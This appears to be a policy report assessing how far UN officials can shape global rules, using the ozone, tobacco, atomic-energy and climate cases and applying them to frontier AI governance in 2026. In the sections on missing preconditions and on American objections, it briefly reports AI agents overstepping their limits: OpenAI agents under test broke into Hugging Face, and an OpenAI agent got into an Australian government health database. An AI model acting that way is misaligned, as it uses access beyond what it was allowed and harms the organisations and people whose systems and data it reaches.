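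Biermann and Siebenhüner (2009), in *Managers of Global Change*, compared nine environmental bureaucracies, from a World Bank department to the UN's climate and desertification secretariats. Most had similar mandates, but their influence varied greatly. Much of the difference came from their leaders and staff (Jörgens, Kolleck and Well 2024, *Introduction*). For example, the desertification secretariat was pivotal in creating a permanent committee to review how countries carried out the treaty, even though most donor countries had not wanted one. This is unusually good evidence of influence, because the secretariat cannot simply have been doing what the most powerful members had asked for.

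Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, looked beyond the secretariats to "epistemic communities", networks of experts who agree on what causes a problem and want similar policies. A UN official may belong to such a network along with scientists and national civil servants. That makes the official more effective, but also makes it harder to tell who persuaded whom.

When Eckhard and Ege reviewed 83 books and articles in 2016, they found general agreement that international officials influence policy. How much influence they have depends on the scope and political importance of the decision. Jörgens and colleagues add that well-documented examples are still fairly scarce, partly because officials hide their preferences or present them as someone else's. If an official gets an ambassador to propose her idea, for example, the record will show only the ambassador's proposal.

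### Seventeen decisions in four agencies

Ege, Bauer and colleagues (2022), in *Under what conditions does bureaucracy matter in the making of global public policies?*, made the most careful attempt to measure this influence. They asked UN staff, governments and outside groups which recent policies had mattered most at the World Health Organization (WHO), UNESCO, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the International Labour Organization (ILO). They then studied 17 of these policies, using documents and 69 interviews.

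The researchers counted a case as influence only if the staff had a clear preference, worked for it and saw it in the final text. They also asked whether the decision would have been different without the staff, a test from *Studying the influence of international bureaucracies* (Biermann, Siebenhüner and colleagues, 2009). A case scored 0.33 if the staff tried and failed, 0.66 if they got part of what they wanted and 1 if they got most of it.

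Ege and colleagues found that staff had influence in 11 of the 17 cases. Staff could influence decisions that were both technically complex and politically disputed, even in agencies with little independence. If a decision was only complex or only disputed, staff had to be able to form their own aims, which takes cohesion, independent leadership and research capacity. Formal powers and independent funds made no apparent difference.

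One of the 11 cases followed the collapse of the Rana Plaza garment factories in Bangladesh. The ILO's staff published a report on gaps in the rules for global supply chains and were careful not to appear to take sides. In 2016 the ILO's members adopted a resolution that included a paragraph the staff wanted, which asked the organisation to review its own standards. Last-minute concessions by the employers' spokesperson also contributed to this outcome.

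AI governance is complex and disputed, so this study is encouraging for an office like Amandeep Singh Gill's. But it covers only long-established social policy agencies. It also measures the content of decisions, and governments can accept a paragraph about reviewing standards without changing anything at home.

Other research is less encouraging. Jörgens and colleagues cite an older argument that international organisations have less freedom to act when one or a few states hold most of the relevant capabilities, as the United States and China do in frontier AI. They also report that governments often passed technical drafts from the UN's biodiversity secretariat with minor changes, but usually amended or rewrote its drafts on highly contested subjects. On this evidence, UN officials will have more influence over definitions and reporting forms for AI than over limits on American laboratories.

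### Mostafa Tolba and the ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists in California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Companies used these gases in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) soon took up the issue. Governments agreed on a research plan in 1977, and UNEP's governing council set up a negotiating group in 1981, according to the chronology in *Protecting the Ozone Layer*, a UN history. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian microbiologist, headed UNEP throughout the talks.

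The first treaty, signed in Vienna in March 1985, promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had wanted controls, but the European Community, home to several large producers, resisted. Governments agreed to keep negotiating and set 1987 as the target for a protocol with limits. In May 1985, British scientists reported large losses of ozone over Antarctica. This made the danger much harder to dismiss, though they had not proved that CFCs were responsible.

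Industry changed its position next. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had opposed regulation, but in 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, which it had commercial reasons to support. American regulators and legislators were threatening to act alone, which would have left DuPont's foreign competitors free to go on selling CFCs. Chemical companies could also hope to sell substitutes. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how producers first opposed a binding agreement, later supported it, and then competed to supply the market for substitutes.

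The American government set out its principles for a strong protocol in November 1986. When Senator John Chafee later asked the chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, whether Chafee's bills on the subject had strengthened the negotiations, Benedick said they had.

Tolba did his most important work in the spring of 1987. UNEP brought together scientists whose computer models gave different forecasts to compare their results for the same possible limits. The results were close enough for Tolba to tell the negotiators in Geneva that scientific disagreement was no longer a reason to oppose controls. He then met the heads of the main delegations in private and suggested figures for the cuts himself. Few UN officials do this, because a government that dislikes the figures can accuse them of taking sides.

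The European Community's position also softened, partly because of a change in the small committee of past, present and future chairs that prepared it. Britain, which opposed strict controls, rotated out of this committee in 1987. Britain could still block a decision in the full committee, but the smaller one could now support stricter limits.

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. They agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century, gave developing countries ten more years and restricted trade with countries that stayed out. In London in 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tonnes in 1986 to 23,000 tonnes in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*.

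UNEP (2016) credits Tolba with devising the model for handling global environmental problems, but he used to head UNEP, so it is not a neutral source. The best independent account is Haas (1992), *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, who conducted more than 35 interviews and used files from UNEP and the US State Department. He concluded that experts affected both the timing and the strictness of the rules, mainly by influencing the United States and DuPont. After those two changed position, other governments and companies faced a different choice.

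It is difficult to say how much of this Tolba caused. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart based on Haas's work, places him in the same network as Benedick and Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency. He and the Americans worked together, so neither side simply persuaded the other. The United States would probably have pressed for limits without him, but it would have had more trouble getting them in 1987 and bringing in developing countries, which had more reason to trust an Egyptian UN official than an American negotiator.

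### Gro Harlem Brundtland and the tobacco convention

The most powerful member state was much less willing in the case of WHO's tobacco treaty. The World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states meet every year, asked WHO's staff in 1995 to study whether a treaty was feasible and in 1996 to start work on one. Little happened until July 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland, a doctor who had been prime minister of Norway three times, became WHO's director-general. She had not proposed the treaty, but she made tobacco one of her first priorities and created a team to work on it. In May 1999 the Assembly agreed to open negotiations.

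Brundtland had an advantage that most UN officials lack, because WHO's constitution allows the Assembly to adopt treaties by a two-thirds majority. Each country then decides whether to join. The Assembly had never used this power before she took office.

By the 1990s scientists had known for decades that smoking kills, so the main disagreement was about money. Finance ministers worried that a treaty would reduce jobs and tax revenue. In 1999 the World Bank published evidence that higher tobacco taxes reduce smoking and usually raise revenue, which health ministers could use in reply. Brundtland appointed experts to examine the tobacco companies' internal papers, which had become public through American lawsuits. In 2000 the experts reported that the companies had worked for years to undermine WHO. After that, delegates who repeated the industry's arguments could expect to be asked where those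 arguments came from.

The companies mostly opposed a strong treaty and offered voluntary rules on marketing. Brazilian diplomats chaired six rounds of talks, which began in October 2000. African and South-East Asian governments pressed for a complete ban on tobacco advertising. The United States, Germany and Japan resisted, and the final text lets a country restrict advertising instead if its constitution does not permit a ban.

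The Assembly adopted the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on 21 May 2003. The United States dropped its objections a few days earlier and signed in 2004, but no president has sent it to the Senate for approval. More than 180 parties have joined, including Germany, Japan and China, the world's largest tobacco producer. They have accepted binding duties, the highest degree on the five-step scale.

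Brundtland probably influenced governments more than Tolba did. Governments had asked for a treaty but then did not pursue it for two years before she arrived, so the timing suggests that she made a difference. But she was carrying out their request, and Guterres has no such mandate for the AI risk framework he wants by late 2027.

The convention could also work without the United States because its main measures help each country that adopts them. If Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, taxes cigarettes, its people smoke less whatever the United States does. But Arvenia can't protect its banks in the same way from someone who attacks them with an AI model that a company trained in California.

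### How the atomic agency began

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Guterres's favourite model for an AI agency, grew out of a proposal by a US president, not a UN official. In 1946 the United States had proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed a more modest plan to the General Assembly, in which governments would give nuclear material to a new agency that would help other countries use it for peaceful purposes.

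American diplomats negotiated the statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency first with a few allies and later with a larger group that included the Soviet Union. UN staff had a minor role. In August 1955 the UN held a scientific conference in Geneva where American and Soviet physicists discussed research that both governments had until then kept largely secret. Governments approved the statute in October 1956, and it came into force in July 1957.

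The agency offered countries help with nuclear technology in return for checks that they were not using it for weapons. These checks were limited at first. The inspectorate that Guterres admires had a president's backing and Soviet consent, but broad inspections came only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's speech.

A similar bargain over AI could offer countries computing power and trained staff, which many governments want, in return for reporting incidents and testing the systems they use. But this would bind the countries that receive help, while the main risk comes from the countries that already have the technology, as it did in 1957. The nuclear powers never accepted the same inspections as everyone else.

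### The nuclear ban and the ceasefire appeal

When the nuclear powers would not disarm, other governments decided to act without them. Norway, Mexico and Austria held conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what nuclear weapons do to people. Campaigners and the Red Cross supplied much of the evidence, and in December 2016 the General Assembly voted to begin negotiating a ban. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained.

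UN officials organised the meetings, and Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, had suggested a nuclear weapons convention in 2008, but governments and campaigners did most of the work. They got a binding treaty within five years because the conference could decide by vote, so no single state could block it. Russia later had that power in the autonomous weapons talks.

None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and none has joined since. The treaty came into force in January 2021, but none of its members had nuclear weapons to give up. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, as earlier treaties did for landmines. That may happen, but so far no country has given up a warhead because of it. An AI treaty without the United States and China would have the same weakness.

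Guterres tried a much faster method in the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. On 23 March 2020 he called for a global ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in need. About 70 governments had backed the call by early April, and 170 UN members and observers had signed a statement of support by late June. No UN appeal on AI has received as much support.

The Security Council took until 1 July to back the appeal, because the United States and China were arguing about whether the resolution should mention WHO. The final text, which did not mention it, demanded a general end to hostilities and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, with an exception for operations against certain terrorist groups. By then the appeal was 100 days old and had lost much of its momentum.

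Some armed groups responded. In Colombia, the National Liberation Army, a rebel group, stopped its attacks for April and then resumed them. The government and communist rebels in the Philippines both declared short truces. In Libya, heavy fighting continued. In early April, Guterres acknowledged a great distance between declarations and deeds.

Most governments were not fighting anyone, so they could comply with the appeal through speech alone, the first degree on the scale. Those who had to change their behaviour were mostly commanders who expected to gain by fighting on. Guterres could offer them neither money nor protection if their enemy broke the truce.

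Kofi Annan had more success as Secretary-General with the "responsibility to protect", the principle that governments must protect their people from atrocities and that other states may have to act if they fail. According to research that Jörgens and colleagues cite, a Secretary-General's campaign for a principle is most effective when he clearly expresses a view that governments and others are already developing, and less likely to work when he takes an entirely new direction.

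### The climate panel and the limits of advice

UNEP and the World Meteorological Organization set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, while Tolba still led UNEP. Like the AI scientific panel, the IPCC assesses existing research and does not prescribe policy. Unlike with the AI panel, governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line. This can soften the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence will find it harder to dispute later.

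The IPCC's first report, in 1990, gave governments a common basis for the UN climate convention of 1992. Its second, in 1995, informed the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, in which richer countries accepted limits on their emissions. The panel's work is a major reason that ministers now rarely begin a negotiation by arguing about whether people are warming the planet.

The panel's reports did not make governments cut emissions fast enough. Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990, even though its warnings have become more certain. Emissions might have risen more without the panel, but nobody can observe that.

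UNEP and Tolba took part in both the ozone and climate efforts, so neither the agency nor its leader can explain why the results were so different. Replacing CFCs affected a few products and a small number of producers, some of which could sell the replacements. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and oil and coal companies had much more to lose. According to a tribute to Tolba from IISD, an environmental research institute, the ozone talks even began with fewer facts about the danger than people now have about global warming.

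Dependence on a few funders is another weakness of scientific panels. Biermann cites figures through 2017 showing that 17 countries provided 95% of the IPCC's income, and the United States alone provided 39%. These governments do not make their payments depend on the findings, but Biermann wonders what would happen if an assessment went strongly against their interests. The AI panel is even more exposed, since its named donors are three governments and one foundation.

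### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

The table compares the cases on five conditions. A "substitute" is something governments or companies could use in place of what they had to give up. "Time" runs from the first warning or proposal to the main result. The last row covers frontier AI at the end of 2026.

| Case | Major powers' consent | Available substitute | Industry position | Scientific agreement | Time |
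|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone protocol, 1987 | Yes; the United States led and Europe followed | Within reach | Opposed, then supportive | Strong enough to act, with gaps | 13 years |
| Tobacco convention, 2003 | Partial; the United States never joined | Partial; nicotine patches for smokers, other crops for farmers | Mostly opposed | Very strong | 8 years |
| Atomic energy agency, 1957 | Yes; the United States proposed it and the Soviet Union agreed | Yes; civilian nuclear technology | Interested in exports | Strong | Under 4 years |
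| Nuclear ban, 2017 | No | None that nuclear powers accepted | Played little part | Strong on the effects of the weapons | Under 5 years |
| Global ceasefire, 2020 | Late | None for the fighters' aims | Not relevant | Strong on the need for health measures | 100 days to a resolution |
| Climate panel and convention, 1988–1992 | Yes for a panel and general promises, no for deep cuts | Expensive at the time | Fossil fuel companies mostly opposed | Growing, now very strong | 4 years to a convention |
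| Frontier AI, late 2026 | Does not hold; the United States opposes a global regulator | Does not hold; no equally capable system with proven controls | Partly holds; some developers want common tests | Partly holds; experts agree on weak controls, less on how likely disaster is | Does not hold; AI changes faster than governments negotiate |

None of the five conditions fully holds for frontier AI, and two partly hold. The conditions differ in importance, so the table should not be used as a scorecard. Scientific agreement on climate was strong, but emissions still rose. Major-power consent mattered most where only the major powers could remove the danger, as with nuclear weapons, and less for tobacco.

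For AI, the answer therefore depends on the measure. Governments can adopt some measures without American or Chinese consent, such as safety conditions in public contracts and national incident response teams. UN officials could promote these as Brundtland promoted tobacco control, with evidence that they work and a common text that each country applies at home. Limits on how companies train frontier models are closer to the nuclear case, and the United States and China, which host most of those companies, would have to agree to them.

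The conditions can also change quickly. At the start of 1985, the European Community was resisting controls on CFCs, and DuPont opposed regulation and had largely stopped looking for substitutes. Less than three years later, governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. The ozone hole over Antarctica and the threat of American regulation helped change their minds.

The July 2026 breach at Hugging Face is a weak parallel to the shock of the ozone hole. The ozone hole returned every spring, and scientists could measure it again. A company can fix a security failure and say the problem is over, and outsiders may have no way to check. Governments would need regular independent tests to keep the danger in view, and they have not agreed on any.

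UNEP had spent eight years preparing when the ozone hole appeared. It already had a negotiating group, a list of the relevant scientists and delegates who understood the subject, so Tolba could act without first organising a meeting. The AI panel and the Global Dialogue could give a future UN official the same advantage, if governments continue them after the 2027 review.

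## Where the route fails: the United States, China, money and the next Secretary-General

The American government supported Mostafa Tolba when he negotiated the ozone treaty. A UN official who wants limits on frontier AI has to work without that support. The United States and China hold only two of the 193 votes in the General Assembly, but Tanner and colleagues report that the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15%.

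These figures are only a rough guide to who can build frontier AI. They leave out smaller facilities, and a company in Paris can rent chips in Texas. But training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together, so few sites can do it, and most of those are under American law.

### What a majority can do without them

Suppose 150 governments vote for a General Assembly resolution that asks developers to let outsiders test every frontier model before release, but the United States and China vote against it. Laboratories in San Francisco and Hangzhou could ignore it. Even a treaty would bind only the countries that joined.

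The 150 governments would still have some power over AI companies as customers and suppliers, probably most of all through access to their markets. A developer that wants to sell in the European Union has to follow the EU's AI Act wherever it trained its model, and the act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. But the EU has postponed the act's duties for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months. Rules on sales can also apply too late. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in OpenAI's own tests, so a check at the point of sale would not have stopped them. A government would have to make safe development a condition of sale and find a way to verify it.

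Fewer countries have leverage through chips. A Dutch company, ASML, makes the only machines that can print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could in theory insist that buyers accept safety tests, but they have moved closer to Washington. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain initiative, in June 2026, and Taiwan endorsed its principles separately. Its declaration is not binding, and several experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise doubted that the initiative had much to offer. Still, a government that has just joined it is unlikely to withhold equipment from American companies.

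Pax Silica could help AI safety by accident. The US State Department is offering grants for a system that records the origin of chips and speeds up their shipment, starting with Panama's ports. An international body checking compliance with an agreement on AI training would need similar records of where chips go.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI, but small countries have to do this together to have much effect, and their dependence on American products makes it harder. Tanner and colleagues report that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many Pax Silica members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. If hospitals in Arvenia, the invented country used earlier, run on an American model, its foreign ministry will hesitate before leading a vote that Washington opposes. Costa Rica and El Salvador, whose ambassadors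 helped lead the UN's AI talks in 2025 and 2026, both joined Pax Silica in June.

### The American objections

The United States led a General Assembly resolution on AI in March 2024, but by September 2025, under a new president, it was rejecting centralised international control. Describing the new approach in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that Vice President J.D. Vance had tried a year earlier to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

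Donald Trump took this position to the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. Arab News reported that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said his government would encourage the technology and "not rein it in". He added the Department of Justice would watch it closely. Kratsios repeated the rejection in the Security Council the next day.

Kratsios's main reason for rejecting international control was democratic accountability. He said that Americans' elected representatives would regulate AI on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He also thinks international control would slow down a technology that could benefit people. In New Delhi he argued that AI could not bring a brighter future under bureaucracies and centralised control,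 as The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reported. Trump also cited the rivalry with China, saying the United States was leading "by a lot".

Trump and Kratsios also doubt that AI is as dangerous as many scientists say. Trump made light of warnings that it could kill everyone. CSIS reports that Kratsios called concern about existential risk an "ideological fixation" in 2025. The administration also wants, for commercial reasons, other countries to build their AI on American technology and adopt American standards.

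The argument about accountability is the hardest for the UN to answer. A world regulator with real powers would take decisions from elected legislators and share them with governments that do not hold free elections. But people outside the United States have no vote there. On the day Kratsios spoke, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Australia's parliament can punish such a breach afterwards, but it has little say over how a company in San Francisco tests its agents.

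Whether delay is a serious worry depends on what governments propose. A licence that needed approval from 193 countries would certainly be slow, but a common form for reporting incidents would cause hardly any delay.

Kratsios left some room for cooperation. Hürriyet Daily News reported that he wanted governments to build their own expertise and share best practices. Washington has since agreed to a narrow channel with China for AI incidents. Under an executive order of June 2026, developers can also voluntarily give the US government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order does not specify what the government should test in that time.

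The framework that António Guterres and Amandeep Singh Gill proposed in Bridgetown would be voluntary and leave each country its own system, which is close to what Kratsios accepts. But Kratsios also told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. If Washington treats every voluntary text as the first step towards a regulator, negotiators will not win its support by weakening the text. UN officials may get further by bringing American testing experts together with their counterparts abroad, without asking for a resolution.

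Negotiators will also find it harder to agree on common definitions if the United States calls all AI "superintelligence". Trump wants official American documents to use that word instead of "artificial intelligence", and Kratsios used it throughout his speech. But the UN's advisory body had named signs of "superintelligence" as a possible reason to create an international agency.

### What China wants from the UN

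China has been much more welcoming. When Guterres launched the Global Dialogue in September 2025, China's deputy foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, called the new institutions a significant step and praised Guterres's efforts (Ma 2025, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*). A year later, Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that the UN should be the "main channel" for governing AI. He wanted a framework with broad support and a stronger voice for developing countries, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua report.

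This position suits China. Developing countries form a large majority in the General Assembly, and many of them share China's complaints about access to technology. In smaller groups such as Pax Silica, the United States chooses the agenda. Fu used much of his speech to attack countries that form exclusive technology clubs and make others take sides. He said every country had the right to choose its own AI products. In July, President Xi Jinping had warned against "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a warning that The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* describes as a rebuke to Washington.

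On safety, Fu asked for stronger regulation and said that people must always have the final decision over military AI. He also told technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight. But neither dpa-AFX nor Xinhua reported any offer to let foreign experts test Chinese models.

Outsiders disagree about how far China would go. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which experts said that Chinese AI law already covers misuse, malfunction and systemic risk, the same categories the international safety reports use. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Others thought recent American models had already begun to change the policymakers' minds.

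China's support is therefore valuable to a UN official who needs votes for the Global Dialogue or a capacity-building fund, but the official can infer little from it about whether China would accept checks on its own developers. The official could find out by making a modest request, for example that Chinese developers report serious incidents using the same definitions as everyone else.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

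China has also created its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. They included 12 Asian and 10 African countries, as well as Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

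Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran, Tanzania and Georgia, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reported that Russia's government accepted the agreement by a decree that took effect on 26 November.

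Formally, WAICO supports the UN. Its members promise to follow the purposes of the UN Charter and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Guterres attended the signing. The next day he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Two weeks later, Fu said that China would keep discussing major questions of AI governance through the UN (China Daily, 2026).

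WAICO could do some things that the UN cannot afford. Its members plan to run joint research and training and to help with using AI in industry and medicine. If China pays for a testing centre in an African country, the UN's fund will not need to. WAICO's members could also agree on a common position before a UN meeting, much as the Group of 77 does.

It could still weaken the UN in two ways. First, a digital minister with a small travel budget may have to choose between Shanghai and New York, and Shanghai may offer her technology as well as a seat. Second, WAICO's members plan to coordinate their national AI strategies. If they settle on their own technical standards while Pax Silica's members follow American ones, the UN will find it harder to get either group to change. The Business Times argues that WAICO can influence how countries use AI without any formal authority.

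WAICO's membership limits it, since no G7 or EU country had joined by late September. Experts quoted by Tanner and colleagues also said that it had few African members, although more than a third of the original signatories were African, and that it was mostly about appearances. The first meeting, in Beijing in November, gave some evidence for and against that last claim. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that some members liked Iran's proposal for such a department, but that Iran's delegates also used the meeting to condemn American and Israeli use of AI in war.

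WAICO has so far done little to help or threaten AI safety. Its members have talked mainly about access. Some of Tanner and colleagues' experts said that Chinese companies have done more for access by releasing open models than China has through diplomacy. But developers can hardly prevent misuse of a model once people have downloaded it, so an organisation that spreads open models without helping countries test them could increase the risk.

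Some governments work with both camps. Kazakhstan, for example, joined Pax Silica in June and signed the WAICO agreement in July. A country with good relations on both sides could help a UN official bring the two groups' technical experts together.

### Unpaid dues

The United States and China, which have nine-tenths of the computing power, are also the UN's largest contributors. The General Assembly sets each member's share of the regular budget, and the United States owes 22% and China about 20%.

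The United States has not been paying its full share and owes the UN billions of dollars, which is the main cause of the organisation's financial crisis, according to Associated Press' *What will the next leader of the UN need* (2026). The shortage has forced major cuts to humanitarian and development work, and UN officials are merging programmes and trying to end hundreds of tasks governments have given the Secretariat. In September 2025 Guterres proposed cutting the 2026 regular budget by about 15% and the posts it pays for by about 19%.

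The Charter's penalty for late payment is weak for a permanent member. A country that owes two full years of contributions can lose its vote in the General Assembly, but a permanent member would keep its seat and veto in the Security Council.

American officials present the dispute as one about results. Mike Waltz, the US ambassador, said the UN's budget had tripled and asked whether world peace had tripled too, according to Infokava's *UN Security Council fails for 10th time to pick Guterres successor*. A member state is entitled to ask what it gets for its money, but withholding dues reduces everything the UN does, including work the state itself might find useful.

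The AI bodies are exposed to these cuts because they have no budget of their own and rely on donations and the Secretariat's shrinking resources. In September 2025 Guterres asked member states to give the panel the resources it needed for timely assessments, according to the UN transcript of the Security Council's debate.

The panel's donors partly protect it from American arrears, and its budget is small enough that small sums matter. Paying to translate its full report into more languages could help more ministries than paying for another launch event.

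### One more Dialogue

Both AI bodies could also run out of time. The panel members' terms end in early 2029. The experts in Tanner and colleagues' discussion pointed out that the Global Dialogue is authorized to meet only once more, in New York in May 2027.

The panel has to present a report at the dialogue every year, but there is no dialogue session yet for 2028. Its co-chairs could still brief the General Assembly, but the audience would be mostly diplomats based in New York, without the digital ministers, companies and campaigners who came to Geneva.

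The dialogue will end by default unless members renew it at the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact, so its opponents will not have to vote to abolish it. Its supporters could probably win a vote, as Russia did with its AI draft. But renewing it over the objections of the United States and Europe would reduce much of its value as a place where everyone meets.

One expert in the July discussion compared the UN's most plausible role to conducting an orchestra. The UN would coordinate existing institutions instead of creating new ones, which would cost less and might worry Washington less. It would still need a regular meeting and staff to prepare it, and neither is certain after 2027.

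### Five governments that can refuse a Secretary-General

In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 members of the Security Council voted for him. A first-term Secretary-General who wanted to condemn American AI policy would know that the United States could veto their second term too.

The pressure is weaker in a second term. Guterres began his in January 2022, and his strongest appeals on AI have all come since. With no third term to seek, he may have felt freer to speak, but ChatGPT also appeared that year, so the timing does not prove it. He still needed the permanent members for money, staff and votes. Arab News noted that his calls for global governance of AI put him at odds with Trump. He had no power to make Trump agree.

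Ivonne Baki, a candidate for Secretary-General, has proposed a single five-year term so that the office-holder could take difficult decisions without worrying about re-election. This would help on AI, but only after the appointment. Candidates would still need to avoid a veto by any of the Security Council's five permanent members, and the easiest way is to say nothing that Washington, Beijing or Moscow strongly dislikes.

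### Ten polls without a winner

The Security Council held its first straw poll on the next Secretary-General on 30 July 2026 and its tenth on 30 November. In these secret polls, each of the 15 members marks every candidate "encourage", "discourage" or "no opinion". A winner needs at least nine votes in favour and no veto. The table gives the leaked results of the tenth poll for the four leading candidates.

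| Candidate | Background | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan | Head of the UN's trade and development body, former vice-president of Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh | Diplomat from the United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues-Birkett | Guyana's ambassador to the UN | 8 | 5 or 7 | 2 or 3 |
| Rafael Grossi | Head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, from Argentina | 7 | 8 | 3 |

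Arab News reports five votes against Rodrigues-Birkett, including two from permanent members, while Wagenheim (2026), in *UN secretary-general race still undecided after 10 straw polls*, reports seven, including three from permanent members. Four other candidates were well behind.

Grynspan had the most support, but two vetoes would block her. Nusseibeh, whom the Emirates nominated only on 21 October, was gaining fastest. The number of permanent members against her fell from three to one in ten days, but she was one vote short of the nine she needed. On 4 December the Council had still not agreed on a candidate, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

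AI has played little part in the reporting on this contest. Human rights groups have questioned Nusseibeh about accusations that her country armed a militia in Sudan, which it denies. Some American legislators want Washington to veto Grynspan because of what they say are her views on abortion. Waltz has said the United States wants someone who can resolve conflicts.

Two of the leading candidates have dealt with AI in their current jobs. In 2025 Grynspan called for countries to create a global AI framework together, centred on people rather than technology. Her position is close to Guterres's, so as his successor she would be sympathetic to his proposal. Grossi has promoted nuclear power to supply AI data centres. He also runs the inspectorate that Guterres once suggested as a model for AI, so he would know better than most what inspections need from governments. It is unclear from these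 records how hard either candidate would press the United States or China once in office.

The Council may still decide in time. It recommended Kurt Waldheim on 21 December 1971, less than two weeks before he took office. If it does not, the UN has no agreed procedure. Arab News reported that Waltz has mentioned a caretaker and that some diplomats think one of the current under-secretaries-general could do the job. There are two loose precedents from the Cold War, the extension of Trygve Lie's term and the General Assembly's appointment of U Thant as acting Secretary-General in 1961, after Dag Hammarskjöld died.

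A caretaker could keep the scientific panel's staff at work and book the rooms for the second Global Dialogue. A caretaker would find it much harder to persuade presidents to negotiate an AI risk framework, because they would expect to deal with someone else within months. Even a Secretary-General chosen in late December would have to appoint a senior team, decide whether to keep Gill and handle the budget crisis, with just over four months left before ministers arrive in New York.

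## Direct lobbying of national leaders, compared with the UN route

Campaigners who want rules for frontier AI can directly lobby the ministers and legislators who make them, as AI companies do every week, without waiting for the next UN Secretary-General. UN officials can advise the same people if a government asks, but they may not campaign inside a member state. Direct lobbying can produce a decision much sooner than a UN negotiation, but the decision comes from one government, and its successor may reverse it.

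### How direct lobbying works

Suppose a campaigner in Arvenia, the invented country from earlier examples, wants AI developers to report serious incidents to the government. She first needs a meeting with a minister or an adviser the minister trusts. Then she needs a specific request, because a minister can agree to "take AI safety seriously" without doing anything, but he has to accept or refuse a clause requiring every company that sells AI to the government to report incidents within three days.

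She also has to ask someone who can grant the request. The digital minister may be able to change government contracts himself, but imposing a duty on companies that sell nothing to the government requires an act of parliament, and therefore the support of the prime minister and a majority. Much lobbying fails because the politician who agrees to a request lacks the power to grant it.

Finally, somebody has to make a decision that outsiders can check, such as a vote or a published contract clause, because a friendly meeting alone does not show that the lobbying worked.

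### What experiments have found

Lobbyists prefer to visit politicians who already agree with them, so those politicians' later votes are little evidence that lobbying worked. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing at random which legislators a group contacts. The experiments below all took place in the United States, and none was about AI.

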